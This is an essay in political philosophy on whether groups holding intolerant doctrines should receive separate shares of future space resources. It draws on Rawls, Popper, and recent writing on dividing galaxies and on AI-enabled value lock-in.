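# Should intolerant doctrines receive their own separate share of future resources?

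## The question and the ideas it needs

Some proposals for the long-term future divide the resources of outer space among groups with rival values and let each group govern its own share by its own rules. This requires little agreement, because a contemplative order, a nation attached to its customs and a movement that wants to fill space with happy minds can each have some galaxies without settling which of them is right. A problem arises with groups that believe their law should bind everyone and would impose it if they could. Should they receive a share like everyone else's, and when would their having one endanger others?

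A doctrine is a system of moral, religious or political values that people hold and would use resources to advance. A doctrine is intolerant if it denies equal liberty to others and its holders would suppress them if they had the power. A separate share is a portion of resources, such as a group of galaxies, that the holders of one doctrine control under their own rules.

There are objections to both granting and refusing a share. Galaxies supply energy and industry, and people with enough of either can act on convictions that were harmless while they were weak. But refusing a share to people who have hurt nobody, because of what they believe, looks much like intolerance. Political philosophers wrote about this problem long before anyone applied it to space. John Rawls gave it a section of *A Theory of Justice*, and Karl Popper discussed it in a much-quoted note.

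### What toleration is

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, a person tolerates something when they judge it negatively, have the power to prevent it, and deliberately refrain from doing so. If they don't judge it negatively, they are indifferent to it or approve of it. People who lack the power to prevent something can only endure it, which is why the entry treats the patience of Epictetus, who was raised as a Roman slave, differently from that of the emperor Marcus Aurelius. Refraining out of respect for other people's autonomy or a desire for reciprocity counts as toleration, but refraining out of fear or self-interest does not.

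Rainer Forst relaxes the condition about power in *Toleration*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He agrees that people who merely endure what they cannot change are not tolerating it. But he thinks a weak minority can still be tolerant if it would not suppress others if it gained power. His version suits the division of space better because it depends on what a group would do after the balance of power had changed, and a division meant to last millions of years has to survive such changes.

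Forst also explains why the concept of toleration cannot settle the matter alone. Anyone who tolerates something has a reason to object to it, a stronger reason to accept it, and a limit past which the reasons to reject it are stronger. These reasons have to come from outside the concept, such as from a theory of justice or a wish for peace, so two people can both favour toleration and draw its limit in very different places.

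Many classical writers excluded the intolerant from toleration. Forst calls the slogan "no toleration of the intolerant" potentially dangerous, because those who call others intolerant are often one-sided and intolerant themselves. John Locke argued in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that the state cannot coerce genuine belief. Yet he concluded, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that it need not tolerate Catholics loyal to a foreign authority, or atheists, whom he thought untrustworthy. Few readers now would accept his view of atheists. His mistake shows the need for the idea of a genuine threat, meaning a danger to the security or equal liberty of others that is supported by evidence and not only by dislike or suspicion.

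Forst responds to this difficulty by distinguishing two things that are both called intolerance: the refusal to accept toleration as a norm, and the refusal to tolerate people who reject that norm. If the two were the same, every limit on toleration would be arbitrary, and toleration would end as soon as anyone set one.

### Intolerant and illiberal doctrines

Augustine's later teaching is a clear example of an intolerant doctrine. He had defended the view that faith must come from within, but when faced with the Donatists, a breakaway Christian movement, he came to hold that force could be a Christian duty where nothing else would save another person's soul. He cited reconverted Catholics as evidence that force worked. He meant it kindly, but the doctrine still put Donatists in danger.

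An illiberal doctrine denies its own members some liberties, whether or not it aims to rule anyone else. For example, the elders of a closed sect might choose members' spouses and ban outside books, but ask only that the rest of the world stay away. Outsiders would have nothing to fear from them. A doctrine can also aim to rule others without denying its own members liberties, or it can do both or neither.

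| | Its members are free | Its members lack some liberties |
|---|---|---|
| **Its holders would leave others alone** | A congregation that anyone may join or quit | The closed sect |
| **Its holders would suppress others if they could** | A republic whose citizens vote and worship freely, and who would rule their neighbours without consent | A church that punishes doubters at home and would convert strangers by force |

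A free republic that wants to conquer its neighbours is the easiest of these cases to overlook. Good treatment of members is poor evidence of how a group would treat outsiders, and a group that treats its members harshly may not want to conquer anyone.

In *The Difficulty of Tolerance*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon discusses two other things that resemble intolerance but are not. A church that refuses its sacraments to people who reject its creed is not thereby intolerant, because the sacraments would lose their meaning if belief did not matter. A state does wrong dissenters if it denies them the vote or the protection of the law, since these keep their meaning whoever has them. Wanting one's own way of life to prevail is not intolerant either. Scanlon, for whom religion has no personal importance, admits that he would be very unhappy if nearly everyone around him became deeply religious,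 even if he kept all his legal rights. On his account, the intolerant also claim a special place for their own values and a right to suppress other ways of living. A doctrine whose followers hope to win over every mind in the universe, but would use only persuasion, is therefore not intolerant.

### Why divide space at all

Separate shares would be unnecessary if people were eventually going to agree about what matters. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that they will. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, they grant that people with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom. But they argue that much of this agreement exists because these goods are useful for almost any purpose, and that people's aims will diverge once they have plenty of them and turn to what they value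 for its own sake. Similarly, two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way each goes, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

Some present agreement also comes from pressure. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church. The United States government pressed the church hard to end polygamy, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. A group with its own galaxy would face far less such pressure, and more of its differences from other groups would presumably last.

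Lasting disagreement need not be a disaster, because people who want different things can trade. Suppose that most people want a good future of a familiar human sort, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that each group would then get very nearly the best future it could imagine, and that a small minority might secure such a deal through trade. If the groups instead ruled everything together, the majority could ban things that it cares little about but the minority prizes.

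*Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted online in October 2025, turns the same thought into a forecast. *Stratified Utopia* distinguishes "mundane" values, such as family life and the admiration of one's peers, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values are satisfied by modest quantities near Earth. Exotic values go on wanting more, and distance hardly matters to them. The forecast is that near resources will go to the first and distant galaxies to the second, and it rests on four premises, each with rough odds:

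- Resources go to whichever values care about them most (75%).
- Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division takes place (50%).
- The two kinds of value still want different resources at that time (45%).
- The division lasts (30%).

Multiplying the odds gives about 5%. These are rough estimates that the essay's author would readily revise. They also cover only one way of matching values to resources. Rivals who all wanted the same galaxies could still split them by treaty, so the chance of some kind of division may be much higher.

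Arithmetic in the essay shows why the arrangement attracts both sides. Let *x* be the fraction of near resources, and *y* the fraction of distant resources, that go to exotic values. The mundane side's satisfaction is 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*), and the exotic side's is *x* + 100*y*. If the sides split both kinds of resources evenly, each scores 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything near and the exotic side everything distant, each scores 100, a gain of 49.5. Nash bargaining, a standard rule that picks the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains, selects this division. Seizing the whole universe would then raise a side's score only from 100 to 101.

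The arithmetic assumes that neither side minds what the other does with its galaxies, but holders of an intolerant doctrine do mind. Suppose the mundane side is intolerant and loses 60 points (an invented figure) for as long as the other side lives by its own values anywhere. It would still accept the sorted split, which leaves it 49.5 points better off than the even one. But it would then score 40 out of a possible 101, so it could gain 61 points by suppressing the other side, compared with one point if it were tolerant. It may therefore accept the bargain and still have a strong motive to break it later.

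One reader of *Stratified Utopia* objected that some people's ideal worlds are horrible to others. For example, one person sees wild nature as full of suffering, while another sees a fully managed environment as torture. The author replied that people who feel so strongly about suffering in nature usually care far more about the vast distant resources than about Earth, and that values those resources can't satisfy seem rare. The author had no good answer for those rare cases, and named contested sacred sites as a more common difficulty. The reply works for people who care mainly about what happens elsewhere, but not for people who object to how others live wherever they live. Even if such people are rare, they remain a serious problem if one group of them holds a large share of resources.

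Decisions about shares could come early. *Carving Up the Future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls that Spain and Portugal negotiated a treaty partitioning the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493, with no maps and no agreement that he had found a new continent. Its author expects that powerful groups may settle the long-term future just as hastily as artificial intelligence advances. Detailed schemes already exist. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters, has considered what kind of auction should determine who gets how many galaxies. The project's scheme lets owners sell their claims, and *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that the rich would permanently buy up other people's galaxies. Sales also matter for intolerant doctrines because shares that start equal may not stay equal.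 MacAskill would rather wait. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists delaying decisions about space governance as one way to keep options open.

Whether intolerant doctrines should get their own share matters only if somebody or something can keep the division in place. *On Owning Galaxies* is sceptical, arguing that a vastly superhuman AI could find some legally binding way to make people sign their property away. If that is right, no doctrine's share is worth much, and the fairness of the division hardly matters.

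### Separate shares and sealed shares

A group with its own share might still be able to harm people outside it. A sealed share is a separate share from which nothing harmful can reach the holders of other shares. People disagree about how far a share could be sealed. *Stratified Utopia* calls for a far stricter seal than a border that stops fleets. Its firewalls would stop information from reaching the inner regions from the outer ones, because people far away might change the values of those nearer Earth by offering trades, presenting arguments or merely broadcasting their existence.

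Even a border that stops fleets would not prevent every serious harm. Forethought's *A Nightwatchman on Every Probe* (2026) describes a "galactic anarchy" of self-governing star systems, none of which can easily conquer another. A single rogue system could still waste common resources in a race for unclaimed stars, create suffering on an astronomical scale at home, or, if physics permits, set off a disaster that spreads at the speed of light. The paper proposes placing a superintelligent AI guardian in every settled system to enforce a short universal code and otherwise leave the inhabitants to govern themselves. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry galaxies out of one another's reach, but that separation will not prevent suffering inside a share.

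For that reason, some writers want every share to meet a minimum standard. *Carving Up the Future* suggests that people who disagree about the best future could still agree to exclude some futures, such as rule by immortal sadistic dictators.

### Ten doctrines and a thousand galaxies

Suppose ten groups of equal size, each holding a different doctrine, divide 1,000 galaxies so that each group gets 100. Nine groups accept the division as fair. The tenth believes that its law should bind everyone, and it accepts only because it is too weak to refuse. The numbers are only illustrative.

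The nine could act together to withhold the tenth share. If they object to the tenth doctrine but hand over the galaxies on principle, they tolerate it. The holders of the tenth doctrine, by contrast, only endure the nine. Forst describes a kind of coexistence in which groups of roughly equal strength put up with one another because fighting would leave them worse off, as Catholics and Lutherans did under the Peace of Augsburg in 1555. This coexistence is fragile because a group that grows stronger may see no further reason to hold back. The tenth doctrine's holders are in a similar position, except that they start out weaker.

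The example doesn't specify whether the tenth doctrine treats its own members well or badly. Its holders may be preparing for a time when they are stronger, or their old ambition may be only ceremonial now. The example also doesn't specify whether 100 galaxies would give them any means of reaching the other 900.

The nine could respond to the tenth doctrine in four main ways. They could tolerate it until it becomes a danger. They could contain it early, limiting its power or spread without destroying it or punishing belief in it. They could allow every doctrine that keeps to its own share. Or they could allow only those that also meet a minimum standard in how they treat the people within their share. Defenders of these answers disagree about whether toleration includes a claim to resources, how much evidence of danger is enough, whether separation can stop force, and whether it can stop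 conversion and extortion. Extortion here means threatening to do something others find terrible unless those others give way.

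## Rawls: tolerate the intolerant until liberty is in danger

In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), the American philosopher John Rawls asks whether justice requires people to tolerate the intolerant. He has in mind political parties whose doctrines commit them to ending constitutional liberties once they have power, and people who reject intellectual freedom but hold university posts. He works out the argument for a religious sect and thinks it extends to these other cases with suitable changes.

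Rawls's argument depends on a thought experiment called the original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it or their own religious and moral convictions. He counts a principle as just if people would choose it in this position. He argues that they would insist on equal liberty of conscience, since any of them might turn out to belong to a faith that a less equal law would suppress. Rawls calls a society well-ordered if its institutions follow just principles and its members accept those principles and know that others do too.

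Rawls asks whether an intolerant sect may complain if others do not tolerate it, under what conditions others have the right not to tolerate it, and for what ends they may use that right.

### May the intolerant complain?

Rawls thinks that people who would suppress others have no grounds to complain when others suppress them. He takes a complaint to be a good-faith protest that someone has broken a principle both sides accept, and here the others are acting on a principle that the intolerant would have used themselves.

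An intolerant believer might reply that he asks nothing for himself that he denies to others, because he holds that everyone, himself included, should obey God and accept the truth. In his view, he is following the right principle and other people reject it.

Rawls accepts that this principle is general and is willing to suppose that everyone ought to obey God. But people disagree about what God requires, and the principle doesn't establish who should decide. In the original position, where nobody knows which faith they hold, people could not agree to let one authority decide for everyone. Each would keep an equal right to work out their own religious obligations. A believer who accepts his church as infallible is using this right, and he remains free to leave the church later. So even if a religion were true, its followers would not be entitled to more legal liberty than other people.

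The original position won't persuade a believer who refuses to set aside the one thing he is certain of. But the point about complaints can stand without it. If he thinks that people who have the truth may suppress people in error, then any group convinced that it has the truth follows the same rule when it suppresses him. He can argue that the group is wrong about the truth, but he can't object to its acting on its conviction, because he would do the same.

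In the example of the ten doctrines, the holders of the tenth would therefore have no complaint in Rawls's sense if the other nine groups withheld the tenth share. But this applies only to people who hold the intolerant principle. A division that lasts for millions of years will mostly affect people not yet born, and a child born into the tenth group has not endorsed its doctrine. Such a child could complain of growing up with nothing because of what earlier generations believed.

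### Why this gives nobody a right to suppress them

*The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* (2015), a reference work on Rawls's philosophy, notes that many people wrongly infer that the nine may treat the tenth group as they like. The principles of justice still determine whether others have treated someone justly, even when that person's own beliefs leave them no right to protest. In a parallel case later in his book, Rawls says that if one egoist deceives another, neither has grounds for complaint because neither accepts any principle of justice, but he also holds that deceit is always wrong.

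Other people may object even if the sect can't. A government that denies someone equal liberty without sufficient reason violates a principle of justice, and any citizen may object to that without speaking for the sect. One of the nine groups might strongly dislike the tenth doctrine and still vote against withholding its share, since a similar vote could later go against any small group with unpopular beliefs. Citizens of a just society also have a duty to uphold its constitution, and they aren't released from it just because other people are disposed to act unjustly.

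This step is a point of logic, so it applies to galaxies as well as to churches. The tenth group has no grounds to complain if it is refused a share, which removes one objection to refusing it, but the other nine still need a reason to refuse.

### When others may refuse toleration

Rawls finds one such reason in self-preservation. Nobody in the original position would give up the right to protect themselves, so justice can't require people to stand by while others destroy the basis of their existence. The tolerant may therefore refuse to tolerate others when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security requires refusing. A ruler who invents a plot to seize a sect's property isn't sincere. Locke presumably was sincere when he excluded atheists from toleration, but Rawls thinks more historical experience would have shown him his mistake.

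A sect that would like to suppress others but poses no immediate danger is a harder case. Rawls thinks people may restrict it only when there are considerable risks to their legitimate interests. As long as the constitution is secure, he sees no reason to deny the intolerant their freedom.

Even without such risks, citizens may use the law to compel the intolerant to respect other people's liberty. If members of a sect beat up unbelievers, the police can arrest them as they would arrest anyone else. The other members can still vote, meet and publish pamphlets, and they lose these rights only if the sect endangers liberty itself.

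The division of the galaxies, and whatever keeps it in place, is the nearest thing the ten groups have to a constitution. The tenth group's ambition alone does not justify refusing it a share. The other nine would need reason to believe that its holding 100 galaxies would endanger their security or equal standing. If some of its members raided a neighbour's star system, the nine could stop the raid and punish the raiders, but the raid alone would not justify taking the group's whole share.

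But enforcement is much harder between galaxies than within a country. Police can usually reach a riot the same day. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to the Milky Way, is about 2.5 million light years away, so help from one would take at least that many years to reach the other. A country can often wait for an attack before responding, but the nine might have to station defences in advance.

### What restriction is for

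Rawls allows the tolerant to restrict the intolerant only to preserve equal liberty under a just constitution, not to maximise liberty. He rejects suppressing some people to make others freer, just as he rejects sacrificing some people to increase total advantages. Permitted restrictions protect principles that the intolerant would themselves accept in the original position.

This rules out some reasons for refusing the tenth group its share. If the nine divided its 100 galaxies among themselves, each would gain about 11, and more people might live in freedom as a result. On Rawls's account, neither that gain nor a wish to punish the tenth group for its beliefs can justify the refusal. The purpose also limits what the nine may do when there is a real danger. If banning certain weapons would remove the danger, they have no reason to interfere with the group's worship or schools as well.

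Rawls's argument about churches leaves a gap when applied to galaxies, because he is writing about liberties such as worship, speech and the vote. The nine could say that withholding galaxies restricts none of these liberties, and Rawls does not establish in section 35 whether a person with a right to toleration also has a claim to resources.

### How free institutions might change the intolerant

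Rawls also gives citizens a reason to expect that an intolerant sect will become less dangerous. The reason comes from his account of how people acquire a sense of justice, which he states as three psychological laws:

- Children whose parents plainly love them come to love their parents in return.
- People who have formed such attachments come to trust their associates in a just arrangement, once they see those associates doing their part.
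- People who have formed both kinds of attachment come to want to uphold just institutions, once they recognise that they and those they care about benefit from them.

Rawls calls these laws tendencies that hold only if other things are equal. They all rest on reciprocity, the disposition to answer in kind. People become attached to those who mean them well and averse to those who don't. He thinks that creatures who answered love with hate either never existed or soon died out.

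The laws also reinforce one another. People who trust their fellow citizens care more about just institutions, because those institutions benefit people they are fond of. As they do their share more reliably, others trust them more. A just society should therefore become more stable over time, up to some limit. Rawls thinks a shared sense of justice can make cooperation safe by assuring each person that others will do their share. Thomas Hobbes had relied on a powerful sovereign to provide that assurance.

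An intolerant sect in such a society enjoys liberties that it would deny to others. Its members worship openly, the courts protect their property, and neighbours who dislike their creed still deal with them honestly. Rawls expects that over time many members will develop some loyalty to the constitution that secures these liberties, and that the sect will tend to lose its intolerance. Citizens who know this can be confident enough to restrict the intolerant only in special cases. He adds that citizens should not think one another incapable of a sense of justice unless equal liberty itself requires it.

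For this to work, the members need only stop wanting to force their religion on others; they can keep the religion itself. This matters because Rawls later came to expect less agreement. *A Theory of Justice* describes a society whose members largely share their basic moral beliefs, while *Political Liberalism* (expanded edition, 2005) treats irreconcilable doctrines as a permanent condition of democracy. Under the later view, a sect could keep its distinctive beliefs forever and still accept liberty of conscience.

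### Sects that are too strong or grow too fast

Rawls allows for two cases in which this process fails. A sect may be strong enough at the start to impose its will, or it may grow too quickly for its members to develop loyalty to free institutions. He calls this a practical dilemma that philosophy alone cannot resolve. Whether citizens should restrict such a sect depends on the circumstances.

The number of intolerant people in a sect can grow even while many members become tolerant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sect has a million intolerant members. In each generation, births and recruits multiply their number by 1.5, and 40% become tolerant. The number still intolerant changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 per generation and falls to about 350,000 after ten generations. If births and recruits instead double the sect in each generation, the factor is 1.2, and the number rises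 to about 6.2 million. In general, if the sect grows by a factor *g* and a fraction *s* of its members remain intolerant in each generation, their number falls only when *gs* is less than 1.

Vicente Medina doubts that the softening happens, calling it "an empirically dubious assumption" in *Militant Intolerant People* (2010). He argues that a group whose message attracts few people will probably stay on the fringe of society, where alienation may make its members more radical. He cites Weimar Germany and the Second Spanish Republic, where extremist parties used their political freedom and helped bring down democracy. He is mainly criticizing Rawls's later view that only a constitutional crisis justifies restricting political speech, but the historical cases also bear on the stability argument.

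Weimar is weaker evidence against Rawls than it first appears. The Nazi Party went from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, so it falls under Rawls's exception for groups that grow too fast. The republic was also only 14 years old when Hitler took office, which gave it little time to win its citizens' loyalty. Medina acknowledges that the United States, with a much longer constitutional tradition, has survived militant groups without permanently giving up free speech.

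The political theorist George Klosko argues, against another scholar's reading of Rawls, that a well-ordered society is a particular kind of liberal democracy. The failure of one badly functioning republic therefore can't refute a claim about well-ordered societies. But nobody has observed a well-ordered society, so nobody has observed an intolerant sect softening in one.

Medina's fringe group is a more serious problem, because it fits neither of Rawls's exceptions. It is small and hardly grows, yet its members stay intolerant. An ordinary country can live with such a group because it remains weak, which would no longer be true if the group received its own galaxies.

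### What a separate share removes

With a tenth of the galaxies, the tenth group would not start out strong enough to impose its law on the other nine. But its members would no longer live under the institutions that were supposed to change them. Rawls's sect lives among citizens of other faiths. The state lets it run its own affairs only if members have a real choice about whether to stay, and the law does not treat leaving a religion as an offence. In a separate share, the holders of the tenth doctrine would write the law, so they could run every school and forbid anyone to leave.

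In the arithmetic above, this pushes *s* towards 1. If a group grows by half each generation and none of its members become tolerant, it goes from a million intolerant members to about 58 million in ten generations.

A defender of Rawls could answer that the division itself is a just institution that benefits the tenth group. The other nine could have withheld 100 galaxies and chose not to. The tenth group's members might come to value an arrangement that treated them fairly, even if they lived far from the other groups. Rawls acknowledges that a society may be too large for most of its members to form personal ties, but he thinks their acceptance of public principles of justice unites them.

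But the tenth group agreed to the division only out of weakness and has not accepted any such principles. Its teachers could tell children that the nine acted fairly, or that unbelievers took 900 galaxies that belonged to the faithful. Rawls's laws require people to know that an arrangement is just, and the nine would have no control over what anyone in the tenth share learned.

Reciprocity might even strengthen the doctrine. If the leaders of the tenth share cared well for their people, the people would have reason to be loyal to them and to the law they taught. Rawls states his psychological laws for just institutions, but he notes that other conceptions of justice would yield other versions. Someone who grows up safe and loved under an intolerant law, and believes it is just, may become attached to it in much the same way.

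People who respond in kind to how they are treated will also resent being refused a share, and those with no galaxies might become more hostile than those with 100. If the nine wanted to rely on Rawls's mechanism, they would do better to offer the tenth doctrine's holders equal citizenship in free societies than to exclude them or send them away with a territory of their own. Some of the nine would need to have free societies and be willing to admit them.

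### Value lock-in

Even a closed society may change, because its rulers die, their successors have other ideas, and children argue with their parents. Value lock-in would remove this remaining hope by fixing a group's values so firmly that later argument or experience could not change them.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's intellectual work, could let a group lock in its values. The group could record its values in great detail as digital data and keep many copies, so that it could find and correct errors. It could then put AI systems in charge of its institutions and have other systems check them against the record. These systems would not grow old or gradually acquire different aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such institutions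 could pursue the same values for millions of years if nothing outside stopped them.

Rawls's psychological laws describe how people's deepest aims change in response to how others treat them, and lock-in would prevent that change. If the tenth group's founders locked in the belief that their law should bind everyone, the other nine groups could treat the founders' successors fairly for a million years without changing the aims of the share's institutions.

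Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), doubt that lock-in is so likely. They defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future and object that the 2022 argument assumes a single "dominant institution" whose military and economic power nobody can contest. No such institution has ever existed. Elections, separated powers and individual rights make it harder for one to arise, and Goldstein and Salib see no clear reason why groups in a plural society would agree to create one.

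This is a good reason to doubt that one set of values will take over everything. It is less reassuring about a separate share, because the tenth group's founders would need to dominate only their own 100 galaxies, and the division would give them that power. If the other nine groups also promised not to interfere, they would be ruling out the outside force that might otherwise break the lock-in. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which some fairly isolated planets govern themselves within a broadly liberal order, but elections elsewhere would not loosen a dictator's hold on one of those planets. They warn that without regular transfers of power, long-lived dictators could entrench bad policies for longer than before.

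Goldstein and Salib also argue that isolation puts a group at a disadvantage. A moralist who retreats to the desert to avoid unwelcome truths may die without followers, whereas preaching to everybody could win him converts but also expose him to an argument that changes his mind. If open discussion favours true ideas over merely catchy ones, the groups that spread will tend to be those that can learn. However, a guaranteed share would protect the isolated group from much of this disadvantage. The tenth group might fall behind in science and still keep all 100 galaxies. It would lose them only if groups had to compete for resources, and competition could also let it win more.

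Trade gives more grounds for hope. Goldstein and Salib point out that even groups that want as many resources as possible can gain by specialising. One civilisation could study propulsion while another learned to turn matter into computers. Both would benefit from the faster progress, because more of the universe passes out of reach every year. The tenth group would then have a lasting reason to deal honestly with outsiders, and some of its members might learn to trust them. But its leaders could leave the trading to a few officials or AI systems and keep everyone else away from outsiders.

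Goldstein and Salib also argue that lock-in may matter little to the case for liberal institutions, because markets serve people well even when they are selfish. This argument is weaker for intolerant people because, unlike people who are merely selfish, they mind how others live.

Lock-in might also make a promise of peace more reliable. Goldstein and Salib report that the 2022 article considers groups with different values striking a bargain and building it into the goals of AI systems. The tenth group could agree, while it was still weak, to put its fleets under systems that would never attack another share. Its members could remain as intolerant as ever. Goldstein and Salib question why anyone would choose such a strong and lasting commitment over ordinary contracts and laws. The nine would have a reason, because the tenth group might break an ordinary contract as soon as it was strong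 enough.

### A weaker presumption

A sealed share would protect outsiders, but it would also cut the tenth group off from people who might persuade it to accept toleration, making the change Rawls hoped for less likely. The nine could delay the division so that everyone first lived under common free institutions for several generations, but this would be risky if the tenth group was already growing quickly. They could also require every share to let its members leave, but someone would need the power to enforce that right.

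Rawls's principles still favour tolerating the tenth doctrine. Anyone who wants to restrict its holders has to show that they endanger other people's security or equal liberty. Doubt about whether they will ever change isn't enough, because they might stay intolerant for ever and never have the means to harm their neighbours. But citizens of Rawls's society can hold back because they expect the danger to shrink while they wait, and the nine would have much less reason to expect that. The nine would need other grounds for thinking it safe to wait, such as a border that the tenth group's fleets can't cross or an agreement that its leaders can't later undo. Without such grounds, they would have the same practical dilemma as citizens who face a sect that is growing too fast to soften in time.

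## Popper and the case for acting early

If the nine groups can't count on the tenth to soften, they may want to act while it is still weak. People who favour early action often cite Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher who moved to New Zealand in 1937 and wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) there. He recalled deciding to write the book on the day he heard that Hitler had invaded Austria, in a 1962 lecture reprinted in China Heritage's *May Fourth 2025 in Erewhon & the Enemies of the Open Society* (2025). The book's famous passage on tolerance is a single paragraph in note 4 to chapter 7.

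### The claims in Popper's note

Popper begins by claiming that unlimited tolerance must destroy itself. If tolerant people aren't prepared to defend their society against an onslaught by the intolerant, he argues, they will perish and tolerance with them. A society that would never resist, whatever anyone did to it, lasts only until somebody strong enough wants to end it. But the claim concerns only unlimited tolerance, so it doesn't follow that a society is in danger whenever it tolerates an intolerant sect.

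He then says that suppressing intolerant philosophies would be "most unwise" as long as people can counter them by rational argument and public opinion keeps them in check. This is advice about prudence, and it applies only while those conditions hold. It doesn't cover a movement that debates politely but is winning over most of the public, because public opinion no longer keeps that movement in check. Popper doesn't say that people may suppress such a movement, either.

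Popper argues that people should nevertheless claim a right to suppress the intolerant, by force if necessary, because the intolerant may refuse to argue. They may denounce all argument, forbid their followers to listen to it, and teach them to answer it with "fists or pistols". Popper mentions the refusal to argue and the use of violence in the same sentence, and doesn't say whether either alone would justify suppression.

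Popper concludes that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law. He says incitement to intolerance and persecution should be a crime, just as incitement to murder, kidnapping or the revival of the slave trade should be.

Popper's theory of knowledge helps explain why refusing to argue could be a reason for using force against someone. It holds that even our best theories may be wrong and that we find our mistakes by letting others criticise them. James Kierstead and Brian Boyd, who went through his letters and lectures for Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration*, show that he defended tolerance on the same grounds, arguing that everyone deserves a hearing because everyone makes mistakes. A movement that forbids its followers to listen has closed off the peaceful way of changing their minds. If it later becomes aggressive, its opponents have little left except force.

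### How much suppression does the note allow?

A popular cartoon presents the note as a plain argument for outlawing intolerant movements. As Kierstead and Boyd point out, the cartoon omits the two sentences in which Popper advises against suppression and describes the people he has in mind.

The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, reads Popper as allowing suppression only as a last resort, against people who use or threaten violence. Much of *The Open Society* warns against giving rulers too much power, so Mounk finds it implausible that Popper wanted governments to decide which opinions are too intolerant to express. Mounk separates the violently intolerant, who attack people or plot coups, from the non-violently intolerant, who hold ugly views about other groups but don't propose to use force against them. In his view, a free society must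 enforce its laws against the first group. It may criticise or shun the second, but it can't jail them for their beliefs.

Mounk also doubts that censorship is needed to stop intolerant views from winning. Fifty years ago, a large majority of Americans thought gay sex and interracial marriage were deeply immoral. Most now support same-sex marriage and see nothing wrong with interracial marriage, and their views changed in a country with unusually few limits on speech. This shows that open debate can defeat intolerance, at least where people on all sides can hear one another, but it is little evidence of what would happen in a population that hears only one side.

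Popper's later writings give the restrained reading more support than the note does. In a 1981 essay, "On Toleration", he wrote that the duty to tolerate an intolerant minority ends when the minority begins to act violently. He thought others should let such groups publish their theories as long as they present them as rational proposals. He had been committed to complete non-violence until the Nazis came to power and Hermann Göring promised to back any stormtrooper who used violence, even against the wrong person.

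But the end of the note can be read more strongly, because Popper speaks there of movements *preaching* intolerance and would make incitement a crime. The journalist Will Harvie concluded in 2019 that Popper would have banned incitement as well as violence. Kierstead and Boyd agree that he would have banned incitement to violence, but reply that his examples of murder, kidnapping and slavery are extreme crimes, and that he never proposed banning speech merely because it offends or hurts people.

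That reply is right about offensive speech, but it doesn't answer the slave trade example. Someone could campaign to revive the slave trade through petitions and votes, all lawfully and without threatening anybody. If the campaign succeeded, the violence that followed would be legal. Popper would treat this campaign as a crime, and a party that hopes to win an election and then outlaw rival religions is doing something similar.

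Other passages go beyond violence. In the 1962 lecture, Popper says an open society must not guarantee freedom of opinion to those who "seriously propagate intolerance". In a version he gave the following year, he wrote "intolerance or violence". Kierstead and Boyd suggest that the last two words explain what he meant by intolerance, but the 1962 version doesn't contain them. "On Toleration" also criticises the idea that people must tolerate everything short of violence, and says they must not tolerate a threat of intolerance once it is getting serious.

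These passages fit together better if Popper was answering two questions: whether the intolerant are entitled to toleration, and whether to suppress them. He consistently says that they are not entitled to it, because they don't reciprocate, but he usually advises restraint in suppressing them. In the 1962 lecture he gives both answers within a few sentences, saying that the tolerant have no obligation to tolerate the intolerant, but that an open society may still tolerate its "lunatic fringe" in times of peace and strength. Only the demand to make incitement a crime is hard to reconcile with this. Popper may not have weighed that sentence as carefully as his readers have. When a publisher asked in 1978 to reprint part of the paragraph, he insisted that all of it be printed, because he had proposed the paradox "only incidentally".

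### Where Popper and Rawls part

Popper and Rawls both think that intolerant people can't demand toleration as something others owe them in return. They also agree that a society may defend itself, and that a secure society should leave a weak sect alone.

Popper and Rawls disagree about whether we owe tolerance to people who won't return it. Popper tells of a community in the Indian jungle that disappeared because it held all life sacred, including tigers' lives, and the tigers did not reciprocate. He thinks the obligation to tolerate ends when the other side won't return it, and whether to tolerate them then becomes a question of prudence. Rawls thinks principles of justice still protect an intolerant sect, so a government that suppressed a harmless one would be acting unjustly, and not just unwisely as Popper would hold.

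Rawls and Popper also look for different evidence. Rawls asks whether liberty is in danger, which depends largely on how strong the sect is and how secure the constitution is. Popper looks at how a movement behaves: whether it argues, what it teaches its followers, and whether it incites persecution. If a sect of 50 people printed leaflets calling for the persecution of unbelievers and nobody read them, Rawls would leave the sect alone, but Popper, going by the last sentence of his note, would prosecute its members.

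Finally, Rawls and Popper have different reasons for patience with an intolerant sect. Rawls expects just institutions to win over its members, whereas Popper relies on argument and public opinion to hold it in check. Popper's reason is no stronger than Rawls's when the sect governs its own share.

### Containment before there is an emergency

Rawls came closer to supporting early action in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He says in a footnote that doctrines rejecting democratic freedoms seem to be a permanent fact of life, which creates the practical task of containing them "like war and disease" so that they don't overturn political justice. Joonas Pennanen observes in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* that Rawls never explains what he means by "contain". Many readers assume that he would allow coercion only when the danger is clear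 and imminent, because the same book describes any suppression of subversive speech as at least a partial suspension of democracy.

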